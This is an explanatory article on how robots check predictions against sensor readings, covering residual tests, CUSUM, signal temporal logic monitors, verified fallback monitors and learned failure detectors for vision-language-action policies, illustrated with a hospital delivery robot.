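# How Robots Check Their Predictions Against What They Perceive: Self-Checks, Separate Sensors and How Each Fails

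## What does a robot compare when it checks its predictions against what it perceives?

A robot acts on predictions. Its plan may imply that a grasp will hold, that a corridor is clear, or that the wall ahead will be four metres away after the robot drives two metres. A *runtime monitor* is a process that runs alongside the robot's other software and checks whether the robot is behaving as required while it acts. Many monitors do this by comparing the predictions with sensor readings, and raise an alarm when the two differ too much.

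Robots still fail often enough to need these checks. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots directed by large AI models, reports results on 42 simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra averaged a success rate of 22.48%, and the best of the purpose-trained robot policies listed averaged 19.34%. How much a monitor helps depends largely on where the prediction and the evidence for testing it come from. If one faulty camera supplies both, they can match perfectly while the robot drives into a wall.

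### The loop and the residual

A delivery robot is driving down a hospital corridor towards the end wall. It carries a laser rangefinder, which times the return of a light pulse, and counters on its wheels. At the start the laser reads 6.00 m. The software merges this reading with earlier ones and with its own past predictions into a *state estimate*, its current best guess about the robot and its surroundings. The planner uses this estimate, which puts the wall 6.00 m away, to compute a plan to drive forward 2.00 m and then turn left through a doorway. The plan implies a prediction that the wall will be 4.00 m away after the drive. The wheels turn, the laser now reads 4.30 m, and the software repeats these steps starting from the new reading.

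The *residual* is the difference between the measured and predicted values, here 0.30 m. The software doesn't have to store the predicted value, 4.00 m, because the starting point and the command already determine it. The comparison does need a second way to obtain the same quantity. Lou, Willsky and Verghese wrote in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (1983) that every failure detection method relies, explicitly or implicitly, on redundancy, meaning relations among the measured variables.

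### One mismatch, four causes

A robot cannot tell from a residual of 0.30 m alone what went wrong. The cause may be a *planning error*, which is a plan that will not work because its reasoning, its model of the world or its state estimate is wrong. For example, the planner's model may convert wheel turns into distance as if the floor were hard, but the corridor has a new carpet and the robot covered only 1.70 m. The cause may also be a perception error, in which the robot did stop 4.00 m from the wall, but the laser beam now passes through a glass panel and returns from a surface 0.30 m behind it. A mechanical fault, such as a motor cutting out early, may have left the robot short. Or the world may have changed because somebody slid the folding partition at the end of the corridor back by 0.30 m while the robot was on its way.

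The right response depends on the cause. On the carpet, the robot should drive another 0.30 m. If the laser misread the glass, that correction takes the robot 0.30 m too far. If the partition moved, the correction makes the robot overshoot a doorway that has not moved. If a motor is failing, the robot should probably not be driving.

More measurements can distinguish between the cases. Suppose the robot also has an ultrasonic sensor, whose sound pulses bounce off glass, and a side camera that measures how far the robot has moved past a fixed door frame.

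| Cause | Laser | Wheel counters | Ultrasonic sensor | Travel past the door frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning error (carpet) | 4.30 m | 2.00 m | 4.30 m | 1.70 m |
| Perception error (glass) | 4.30 m | 2.00 m | 4.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Mechanical fault (motor) | 4.30 m | 1.70 m | 4.30 m | 1.70 m |
| Changed world (partition) | 4.30 m | 2.00 m | 4.30 m | 2.00 m |

Take away any one of the last three columns and two of the causes look alike.

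Control engineers turned this kind of pattern into a design method. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, designed "detection filters" for linear systems, whose error signals indicate whether a failure lies in an effector (a motor or other device that applies force), a sensor, or the dynamics of the system itself. If sensors can measure the system's whole state, a single filter can cover all of these. Another approach, which Willsky (1984) describes in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, runs a bank of filters in parallel. Each filter assumes one hypothesis, such as "nothing has changed" or "this sensor has developed a bias", and the method shifts probability towards the filter whose residuals stay small relative to what its hypothesis predicts. The bank covers only the failures its designers modelled. Willsky cites a result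 that the method converges on the model in the bank closest to the real system, so an unmodelled failure may be misidentified as whichever hypothesis is closest.

The four labels also overlap in some cases. If a perception error last week put the wall in the wrong place on the map, a plan computed from that map today contains a planning error.

### What counts as a prediction

In a state estimator, the prediction is a number with an uncertainty attached. The Kalman filter, a standard estimator, alternates between predicting and correcting. In Willsky's notation, without the bias terms, the prediction and the residual are:

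x̂(k+1|k) = A x̂(k|k) + B u(k)

γ(k+1) = y(k+1) − C x̂(k+1|k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u the command, y the measurement and γ the residual. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how commands change it and how the sensors read it. For the delivery robot, the only state is the distance to the wall, so A and C are 1, B is −1, and the two lines reduce to 6.00 − 2.00 = 4.00 and 4.30 − 4.00 = 0.30. The filter computes the residual's expected variance, V = C P C′ + R, where P is the variance of the predicted state and R is the variance of the sensor noise. With a standard deviation of 0.08 m for the predicted position and 0.06 m for the laser, V is 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.0100 m². Residuals of around 0.10 m are therefore normal, and this one, at 0.30 m, is three times as large.

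The filter then uses the same residual to correct its estimate, adding Kγ, where the gain K = P C′/V is 0.64, and arrives at 4.19 m. A monitor that compares the laser with this corrected estimate finds a gap of only 0.11 m, because the correction has already removed nearly two thirds of the mismatch. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the monitor uses the estimate from before or after the correction.

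Uncertainty can trigger a check even before a mismatch appears. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, stored its position in a model with a probable error, which started at 0.1 feet. *Research and Applications*, a report to NASA by Raphael, Duda and colleagues for the year to October 1971, describes a design in which the software increased this error after every movement. When the error exceeded a tolerance, the robot photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb, computed its position from the picture and reset the error.

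Shakey's planner, STRIPS, worked with a different sort of prediction, the expected effect of a plan step. It described each action by its preconditions and the statements it should make true or false. For instance, "push box 1 to box 2" should make "box 1 is next to box 2" true. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how a second program, PLANEX, used these descriptions. For each point in the plan, PLANEX extracted the minimal set of statements that must hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action, it tested these sets against the model, working backwards from the goal, and executed the step belonging to the latest set that held. If none held, it called for a new plan.

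Fikes described how he expected a run to go in which the robot has to bring three boxes together using a model that has three errors. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box missing from the model, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. It reaches the first box's supposed position, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the location. In the corrected model, the first two boxes are already together, so PLANEX skips the push. The robot then finds that a door listed as open in the model is closed, and STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors.

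PLANEX compared the plan with the robot's model of the world, and new information about the world reached that model only when an action routine happened to bump into something or take a picture. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, left perception out of his plan monitor and supplied new information as ready-made logical statements. Current planning systems still follow much the same cycle. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, describe systems that update their state after each action and plan again if the observation is unexpected. Such a system can store one supposed state of the world instead of a probability distribution over many. This reduces the computation needed for planning, but it gives the planner no basis for choosing actions that might reveal that the supposed state is wrong.

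Predictions are harder to find in learned policies. A *vision-language-action (VLA) policy* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Developers typically start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. Many VLA policies issue an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before querying the policy again. Chunking saves computation and makes motion more consistent. However, *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) notes that a robot that runs a whole chunk without new observations responds poorly to changes and accumulates errors. Many systems therefore execute only the first part of each chunk.

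A chunk of actions implies a prediction. If the actions lift a cup and carry it to a shelf, the cup should rise with the gripper in the camera image. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this implied prediction as a test. Its chunks each hold 50 actions of 100 milliseconds, or five seconds of motion. In the paper's illustrated example, an object slips inside the gripper at step 15, but the policy receives no new image until step 50, so the arm continues for 3.5 seconds as if the grip were secure.

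To predict what the robot should see as it carries out the chunk, they add a *world model*, a learned model that predicts future observations or states, usually given the robot's actions. It uses the latest image, the remaining actions and the robot's expected joint positions to predict the features of the next few images. Features are compact lists of numbers that summarise an image. Each time a real image arrives, the monitor computes the distance between its features and the predicted ones. This distance corresponds to the earlier 0.30 m.

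When a robot's predictions don't match what it perceives, some of the mismatch will come from errors in the model that made the predictions rather than from the robot's behaviour. *PiL-World* (2026) presents a world model that generates full camera views from an action chunk, so that developers can test a policy without running a real robot at every step. Success rates estimated with the model differed from those measured on real robots by 12.0%, compared with 63.2% for the baseline.

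Predictions can also be sentences. In DoReMi, one of the systems in Qin and colleagues' survey, a language model writes conditions that should hold during the next skill. A second model, which processes both images and text, tests these conditions at regular intervals and stops the skill if one fails. The survey also covers checks that accept, reject or rank proposals before the robot acts. These checks can catch a bad plan, but they run before the action has had any effect that a sensor could register.

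### Early history

Robotics and control engineering both began studying this comparison around 1971. Munson (1971), at the Stanford Research Institute, argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. Fikes built PLANEX for the same robot project. Beard's thesis on detection filters, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dates from the same year. By 1975, when *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* appeared, engineers could choose between filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures and statistical tests on the residuals of ordinary filters. Computer science came to the problem from software testing, where *runtime verification*, a name that dates from a 2001 workshop, means monitoring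 a running program against a property written in a formal language, for example "the robot never enters a doorway unless the door is open". Software can generate the monitor automatically from the property, and researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed early tools that did this for spacecraft and rovers. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists later robotic work, including RV-BIP, a tool that produces monitors for an autonomous rover from formal descriptions.

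### What a check shares with the planner

All these monitors share something with the system they monitor. The amount matters because one fault in a shared part can make both the planner and the check wrong, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The most dependent checks read the planner's activations, the numbers inside its neural network as it runs. A less dependent check might reuse only the planner's model, or its encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. A more independent check has its own model but receives the same sensor data as the planner. Even with different sensors, the two may rely on the same state estimate, clock, map or calibration. If those are separate too, the planner and the check still share the training data and the specification, the statement of what the robot should do.

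Three kinds of check recur in the literature, each covering a different range of this scale. A *shared-state self-check* reads the planner's own activations, outputs or state estimate. A *separate model on the same sensors* separately processes the camera or other sensor data that the planner receives. A *separately sensed check* takes its evidence from sensors and processing that the planner does not use.

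| Possible shared part | Shared-state self-check | Separate model on the same sensors | Separately sensed check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | often | no | no |
| Model or encoder | often | no | no |
| Sensor data | yes | yes | no |
| State estimate, clock, map, calibration | usually | often | sometimes |
| Training data, specification | usually | often | often |

On the delivery robot, a self-check might compare the planned 4.00 m with the corrected estimate of 4.19 m. A second program that separately computes the robot's position from the laser data would be a separate model on the same sensor, and the glass panel would make its estimate wrong too. The ultrasonic sensor, with its own processor, would provide a separately sensed check as long as the planner does not use it.

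Real systems do not always fit one column. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* adds a new predictor, but it works in the policy's own feature space, so the check also misses whatever the policy's encoder leaves out. Liu and colleagues' monitor is more independent, with a separately trained encoder and world model. It still receives the same camera images and joint readings as the policy, plus a short summary of the policy's features, and its training runs come from the same family of simulated household tasks. For comparison, they also tested a plain self-check, a probe that reads the policy's features directly. Shakey's touch sensors, seven "catwhiskers" and a push bar, could detect a box that was missing from its camera-built model. This was close to a separately sensed check, except that the results of a collision went back into the model that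 the planner used.

Separate sensors do not catch the errors in the bottom rows of the table. If the delivery robot moves at 1 m/s and its clock stamps every reading 0.3 seconds late, the laser and ultrasonic readings will both be off by 0.30 m, so they will match. If the specification names the wrong doorway, the robot can stop exactly 4.00 m from the wall, with every residual at zero, and still deliver to the wrong room.

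## How does a mismatch become an alarm?

A residual of 0.60 m would be alarming from a good laser rangefinder, but from a cheap sonar in an echoing corridor it may be ordinary noise. Monitors therefore usually scale a residual by its expected spread before comparing it with a limit. Suppose the delivery robot predicts that the wall is 4.00 m away and a sensor measures 3.40 m. The Kalman filter puts the variance V of the residual at 0.04 m², which is a standard deviation of 0.20 m. The *normalised residual*, in squared form, is:

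q = γ² / V = (3.40 − 4.00)² / 0.04 = 0.36 / 0.04 = 9

The 0.30 m residual from the carpeted corridor also scores 9, because its standard deviation was only 0.10 m.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and V is correct, q follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. On a sound robot, 99% of scores then fall below 6.63. A monitor set to give false alarms on 1% of checks uses this value as its limit, so a score of 9 raises an alarm. When several measurements arrive together, γ becomes a vector and V a matrix, and q = γ′V⁻¹γ has one degree of freedom per measurement. For two measurements the 99% limit is 9.21, so a score of 9 would not raise an alarm.

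The test depends on an accurate V. If the real noise has twice the standard deviation that the filter assumes, about 20% of checks exceed the limit even when nothing is wrong. If the filter overstates the noise, real faults go undetected. Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, adjust their filter's noise settings until q averages about 1 on healthy runs, because this chi-square distribution has a mean of 1. In their simulations of four robots sharing three tasks, the averages for healthy robots lay between 0.83 and 1.10. Even with a correct V, estimators that use this test to discard outlying measurements sometimes reject a correct sensor.

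### Ten checks a second

At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per check produces about six false alarms a minute, and only one 30-second run in 20 would finish without any. Raising the limit to 17.6 would reduce false alarms to one an hour. But at this noise level, only residuals above 0.84 m would exceed the new limit, so the 0.60 m error would go undetected.

Cline and colleagues instead require several high scores in a row. If successive errors are roughly independent, requiring K in a row cuts the false-alarm rate from α per check to about α^K, but delays the alarm by at least K − 1 checks. At ten checks a second, with α at 1% and K at 3, a false alarm comes about once in 28 hours and the extra delay is at least 0.2 seconds. Small faults also become very hard to catch. A fault that shifts every residual by one standard deviation pushes about 6% of checks over the limit, so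 it takes nine minutes on average to get three in a row.

Their detector had trouble with small faults too. It tracks each robot's progress through its task as a number from 0 to 1, checks it every 0.1 seconds and computes the test statistic over a window of 15 checks. In one run it flagged a slipping robot after eight checks. Cline and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 12% at a slip bias of 0.020, 76% at 0.036 and 100% from 0.044 upwards. The figure was 8% with no slip, so the detector could hardly distinguish a slip of 0.020 from none. This is partly because the filter adapts its noise settings as it runs, which can mask a small bias at first.

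### Small errors that last

A limit on each check ignores all the earlier checks. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the version for upward shifts, where z is the residual in standard deviations:

C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + z(n) − k), with an alarm when C(n) > h

The test subtracts a constant allowance, k, from the sum at every check. When the robot is working properly, z averages zero, so the sum tends to drift down, and the test resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. A lasting error larger than k makes the sum climb. The best choice of k is half the shift that the designer wants to detect.

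Suppose k = 0.5, h = 5, and the residuals are 1.4, 0.7, 1.9, 0.2, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.8 standard deviations. None reaches 2.58, the single-check limit for q = 6.63. The sum after each check is 0.9, 1.1, 2.5, 2.2, 3.3, 3.9 and 5.2, so it exceeds h and triggers the alarm at the seventh check.

A higher h gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay before a real one. The figures below come from Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas reproduces, and assume ten checks a second, k = 0.5 and a lasting error of one standard deviation.

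| Alarm limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 94 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 | 3.9 hours | 2 seconds |

Doubling h doubles the delay but makes false alarms 150 times less frequent. A monitor that watches for shifts in both directions runs two sums, so it gives false alarms twice as often, every 47 seconds for h = 5. Raising an alarm on any single residual beyond three standard deviations is worse in both respects, since it gives a false alarm every 37 seconds and takes 4.4 seconds to catch the same error.

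*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory behind this trade-off between false alarms and delay. When the false-alarm rate per check, α, must be low, no test can have a worst-case average delay much below |log α| / D checks. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of readings after the change differs from the one before it. CUSUM reaches this bound as α approaches zero. For normal noise and a shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to catch. In the survey's example, the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500, too little to see in a plot of the raw data. CUSUM with an alarm limit of 2 detects the shift 60 samples later. A limit of 1 would allow a faster reaction, but it causes a false alarm at sample 112.

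A single-check limit catches sudden large faults faster. A residual of four standard deviations crosses it immediately but adds only 3.5 to the sum, so engineers often run both tests.

The figures also depend on successive errors being independent, and on a robot they often aren't. Two camera images taken 0.1 seconds apart show the same shadow and reflection, so their errors tend to be in the same direction. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 checks gives one in 38 if each error carries over half of the previous one. The standard remedy is to model this dependence and apply CUSUM to the part of each error that the model doesn't predict.

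### Requirements with a margin

A surprising reading need not be a dangerous one. If the wall turns out to be 3.40 m away instead of 4.00 m, the robot still has plenty of room. Runtime verification tests the readings against a written requirement instead of an expected value. For robots, engineers often write the requirement in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for quantities that vary continuously over time. "Always stay at least 0.5 m away from the trolley during the next two seconds" becomes:

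□[0,2] (dist(t) ≥ 0.5)

The box means "always", and the brackets hold the time interval. A diamond, ◇, means "eventually", and formulas can also use "and", "or" and "not", according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026).

In STL, a formula is true or false of a recording, and it also has a margin, called robustness. For this formula, the margin is the smallest value of dist(t) − 0.5 over the two seconds. "Eventually" takes the largest value instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "not" reverses the sign. A negative margin means that the recording violates the formula, and *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) explains that the margin's size measures how badly.

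Suppose the delivery robot has to pass a parked trolley. The table shows the distances its plan implies, the distances it then measures, and the squared normalised residual for a standard deviation of 0.20 m.

| Time | Predicted distance | Observed distance | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | 1.60 m | 1.60 m | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 1.20 m | 1.10 m | 0.25 |
| 1.0 s | 0.90 m | 0.70 m | 1.00 |
| 1.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.45 m | 3.06 |
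| 2.0 s | 1.00 m | 0.70 m | 2.25 |

The predicted trace has a margin of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 m, so the plan satisfies the requirement. The observed trace has a margin of 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 m, so the robot violates it. The residual test raises no alarm, because q stays well below 6.63 throughout. With the wall at 3.40 m, the test does raise an alarm, although the robot is 2.90 m clear of the limit.

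### When the verdict is "unknown"

While the robot is still moving, the recording is incomplete. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to add a third verdict, "unknown", and compute upper and lower bounds on the final margin. After one second beside the trolley, the closest reading is 0.70 m. The final margin cannot exceed 0.20 m, because later readings can lower the minimum but not raise it, and it could be as low as −0.50 m if the robot hits the trolley. This range includes zero, so the verdict is "unknown". Half a second later the robot measures 0.45 m, the upper bound drops to −0.05 m, and the verdict permanently becomes "false". *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives an efficient algorithm for computing these bounds as data arrive.

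Some requirements can never be finally judged true or false. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. The robot breaks the conference room rule as soon as it enters while the room is busy, and it meets the break room requirement on its first visit. But no finite recording can show whether it will keep returning to the offices forever.

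Missing readings can also leave the verdict "unknown" after the run has ended. Suppose the sensor drops out between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds and reads 0.70 m just before and just after the gap. If the robot could have been moving at up to 1 m/s, it may have come as close as 0.20 m and backed away again, so the verdict stays "unknown". If the wheel counters show that it never exceeded 0.3 m/s, it cannot have come closer than 0.55 m, and the verdict is "true". *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, includes such background knowledge in its definition of a monitor. The monitor outputs "true" if every run of the system that fits the observations satisfies the requirement, "false" if every such run violates it, and "?" otherwise.

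When a monitor returns "unknown", a robot's next step depends on whether waiting would help. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) therefore divides "unknown" into several verdicts. One means that the monitor cannot decide yet but will never observe a violation, and another means that it cannot decide yet but will never observe the requirement being met. A third means that no further observation can settle the matter either way, for instance because no sensor points at the trolley, so the robot has to look from somewhere else.

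Designers must also decide whether missing evidence should count as a reason for alarm. Cline and colleagues decided that it should not. When a robot's progress reports stop arriving, the uncertainty in the detector's filter grows, and above a set level the detector stops declaring new faults. This avoids false alarms when a healthy robot has only lost its radio link, but it delayed the detection of real faults by tens of checks.

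### Forecasting a violation

By the time a distance falls below 0.5 m, it may be too late to act. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that ordinary software can often stop at a violation and try something else, but a car cannot undo what it has already done. A monitor for "keep at least 1 foot away from other cars" should therefore test a stricter condition that leaves room to stop.

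For example, suppose the delivery robot is driving straight at a closed door at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs v²/2b = 0.50 m to stop, so to stay 0.5 m from the door it must start braking by the time it is 1.00 m away. It can travel another 0.10 m in the 0.1 seconds between checks, so the monitor has to raise the alarm at 1.10 m. At 0.90 m, the robot still has a margin of 0.40 m under the original rule, but it can no longer stop in time to avoid breaking that rule.

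*Predictive runtime verification* generalises this calculation. The monitor uses the latest state and a model of how the system moves to work out which futures are still possible. If all of them violate the requirement, it can output "false" before the violation happens, and if none do, it can output "true" early. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) applies this method to formulas that nest one time condition inside another, such as "within ten seconds, reach the charger and then stay there for five".

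The forecast is wrong if the model is wrong. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1.00 m to stop. An alarm at 1.10 m then comes far too late. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) pairs a predictive monitor with a conformance monitor, which checks whether the system's events still match a formal model of its behaviour.

### Checking the assumptions of a proof

Engineers sometimes prove mathematically, before a robot runs, that its controller can never cause a collision. The proof is about a model of the robot, which includes assumptions about its brakes, its sensors and the behaviour of others. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to generate a runtime monitor from such a model. The monitor checks whether the model allows each step from one state to the next. The safety proof applies to the real run as long as every step passes this check. If a step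 fails, the monitor triggers a simple fallback action, such as stopping.

The running example is a water tank with capacity m that currently holds an amount x. The controller makes its next decision within ε seconds. Until then, it may choose any flow between −1 litre per second, which drains the tank, and (m − x)/ε. A computer-checked proof shows that under this rule the amount always stays between 0 and m. If a ten-litre tank holds 9.8 litres and decisions are one second apart, the highest permitted flow is 0.2 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.5, the monitor blocks the request before the valve moves. If the controller requests 0.2 but the tank holds 10.3 litres a second later, no run of the model could have produced this reading. Perhaps a second pipe is leaking into the tank.

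The fallback can replace a bad command before the command takes effect. But when the physical system deviates from the model, the fallback can respond only after a measurement shows the deviation. Mitsch and Platzer can then guarantee safety only if there is a limit on how far the real system strays from the model.

This type of monitor works without any knowledge of how the controller reaches its decisions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies it to a neural network that sets a car's velocity. The car must keep its position p above zero, and the monitor accepts a new velocity v⁺ only if p + Tv⁺ > 0, where T is the time until the next decision. At p = 4 m and T = 0.5 s, a velocity of −6 m/s passes because the car would still be at 1 m, while −9 m/s fails. The monitor also checks that the controller leaves the position variable unchanged and resets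 its clock. This approach resembles Simplex, an older design in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one. Simplex monitors check whether the commands are safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors also check the rest of the model and come with a proof of their own correctness.

The original method assumed that sensor readings were exact. In the 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer extended it to sensors with a bounded error and to actuators, such as slipping wheels, whose effect can differ from the command by a bounded amount. If the delivery robot's safety proof allows for 5% slip, a commanded drive of 2.00 m may cover anything from 1.90 to 2.10 m. On the carpet, the sensors measured 1.70 m, so the proof no longer applies unless they could be off by 0.20 m. A residual test would flag this drive as improbable,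 whereas the ModelPlex monitor flags it as impossible under the proof's assumptions. To set the limit, the designer of a residual test has to estimate a noise distribution, while the designer of a ModelPlex monitor has to choose a hard bound. A bound wide enough to cover every floor in the hospital may force the robot to drive very slowly.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies both methods to a controller in a larger system, the open-source self-driving software Autoware. Its model treats the control signal as constant while the vehicle moves. Simplifications like this make a proof feasible, but they need to be checked on the road.

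### Thresholds from successful runs

Learned monitors rarely have a noise model or a proof that can be used to set their alarm limits. For instance, the distance CheckVLA computes between predicted and observed image features has no known distribution, so its limit can't be taken from a chi-square table. A *conformal threshold* is instead calculated from recorded successful runs.

Suppose developers record 99 successful runs and keep the highest anomaly score from each. To flag at most 5% of future successful runs, they use the 95th smallest score as the threshold and raise an alarm whenever a new run's score exceeds it.

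To see why this works, suppose one more successful run is added, making 100. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable; independent runs under identical conditions are one example. The new score exceeds the 95th smallest recorded score exactly when it ranks 96th to 100th, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, or slightly less if scores can tie. In general, with n recorded runs and a target of α, the threshold is the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 5% target, developers need at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score.

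The derivation doesn't assume that errors are normally distributed or that the checks within a run are independent. Each run contributes only its maximum, so the 5% applies to whole runs and the problem of six false alarms a minute doesn't arise.

However, the 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developers might have recorded. The true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which using 999 runs would reduce to 0.7. The 5% is also an average over tasks, so a monitor meets the target exactly if it never flags a run on the easy three quarters of a robot's tasks but flags 20% of successful runs on the hard quarter.

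The threshold doesn't guarantee any level of recall, because it is calculated without failed runs. A monitor that scored runs at random would meet the 5% guarantee but catch only 5% of failures. Only tests on real failures can show whether a score is higher for failures than for successes. If failures are rare, most alarms may be false even when the monitor meets its guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when conditions change. If the hospital replaces its lamps and every image now differs a little more from its prediction, half of all successful runs might exceed the old threshold. The change can also lower the scores, so that the false alarms disappear but the monitor misses some failures it used to catch. Retraining the policy, moving the robot to another ward or giving it longer tasks can break exchangeability as well. The new scores alone don't identify the cause, because a rise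 in alarms looks much the same whether the lamps have changed or the robot has started to fail.

### Written rules or learned scores

A written rule can forbid an event, such as a robot rolling down a staircase, even if nobody has ever recorded an example of it. Rules can also express order and timing, such as "do not enter until the door has been open for two seconds". When a robot breaks a rule, developers can see which rule it broke and when.

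But every elementary statement in an STL formula needs a number that the software can compute from the robot's state. The distance to a trolley is such a number, if the robot has detected the trolley. It's much harder to write a formula for a neatly folded towel or a cup that is about to slip. The rules also cover only what somebody thought of, so a robot can satisfy all of them and still fail at its task.

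Learned anomaly scores have roughly the opposite strengths. They need no definition of a folded towel, only recordings of successful folding, and they can detect a failure that no rule describes. They measure resemblance to those recordings, so a striped tablecloth may raise the score even though the robot is doing fine. If the robot smoothly picks up the wrong patient's cup, the score may stay low because the motion looks like hundreds of successful ones. An alarm from such a score also doesn't show what went wrong, which makes it harder to choose a response.

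Some recent work tries to combine the two. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies temporal logic to embeddings (a neural network's image features), and *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses camera-based monitors whose requirements change. With embeddings, a developer can write "the cup is upright until it reaches the shelf" without working out a formula for "upright". The timing in the rule is exact, but whether the cup counts as upright depends on the network. If the network represents tilted and upright cups alike, the margin will be positive even when the cup is tilted.

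## What can a robot learn about its errors from its own internal signals?

A learned monitor can score data that the policy already produces. Each time a VLA policy runs, it computes thousands of activations and then a chunk of actions, most of which are for future time steps. A shared-state self-check looks for signs of error in these activations and actions.

Checking a policy's own activations needs no extra sensor, and the policy has already done most of the computation. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, timed a simple readout of a policy's activations at 0.026 milliseconds. Robometer, a separate model with four billion parameters that estimates a robot's progress from video, took 550 milliseconds, too slow for ten checks a second. The activations may also differ before a failure is visible, when an arm about to miss a cup still looks much like one about to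 grasp it. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, write that a policy's features signal failure before it shows in the scene, but that developers must refit the monitor for each policy.

Most experiments on these monitors report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on where the alarm limit is set, so a high value doesn't guarantee a useful alarm.

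### Comparing successive plans

A policy that issues action chunks often plans the same moments twice. Suppose it plans 16 actions, the robot carries out eight, and the policy then plans 16 more. The last eight actions of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same period. If the old chunk would take the robot to the left of a box and the new one to the right, something may be wrong.

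*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces STAC, a monitor based on this comparison. STAC is designed for policies that produce chunks by diffusion, gradually turning random noise into actions. Such a policy chooses at random among good options, so two single chunks can differ even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore draws a batch of chunks each time and measures a statistical distance between the old and new batches over the steps they share. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs. Like CUSUM, the sum picks up small disagreements that persist, but it has no allowance to bring it back down, so a slow successful run ends closer to the limit than a quick one.

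In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC classified 96% of runs correctly. With box sizes that were not in its training data, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. A detector that measured how unfamiliar the policy's encoded observations were flagged all of these successes, while STAC flagged 7%. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and gave one false alarm in 10 successes. Only 10 successful runs were available to set its limit, so even a limit at the highest recorded score could not guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 11, or 9%.

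STAC raises no alarm when a policy consistently follows a wrong plan, and it caught only 44% of failures in tests dominated by this problem. Agia and colleagues therefore paired it with a general model that judges video of the run. The combined system, Sentinel, caught 93%, although the video model took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues present Sentinel as a way to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them.

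STAC has not transferred well to large VLA policies. The original draws 256 chunks at a time, which a small policy can do in parallel. *SAFE* (2025), which proposes a rival monitor, tested STAC with ten chunks. Drawing ten took 1.5 times as long as drawing one for the VLA policy π0, and 2.2 times as long for its variant π0-FAST. On a simulated benchmark, STAC's AUROC was 0.85 for π0-FAST on one set of tasks but 0.48 for π0, no better than guessing. The smaller batches may be part of the reason.

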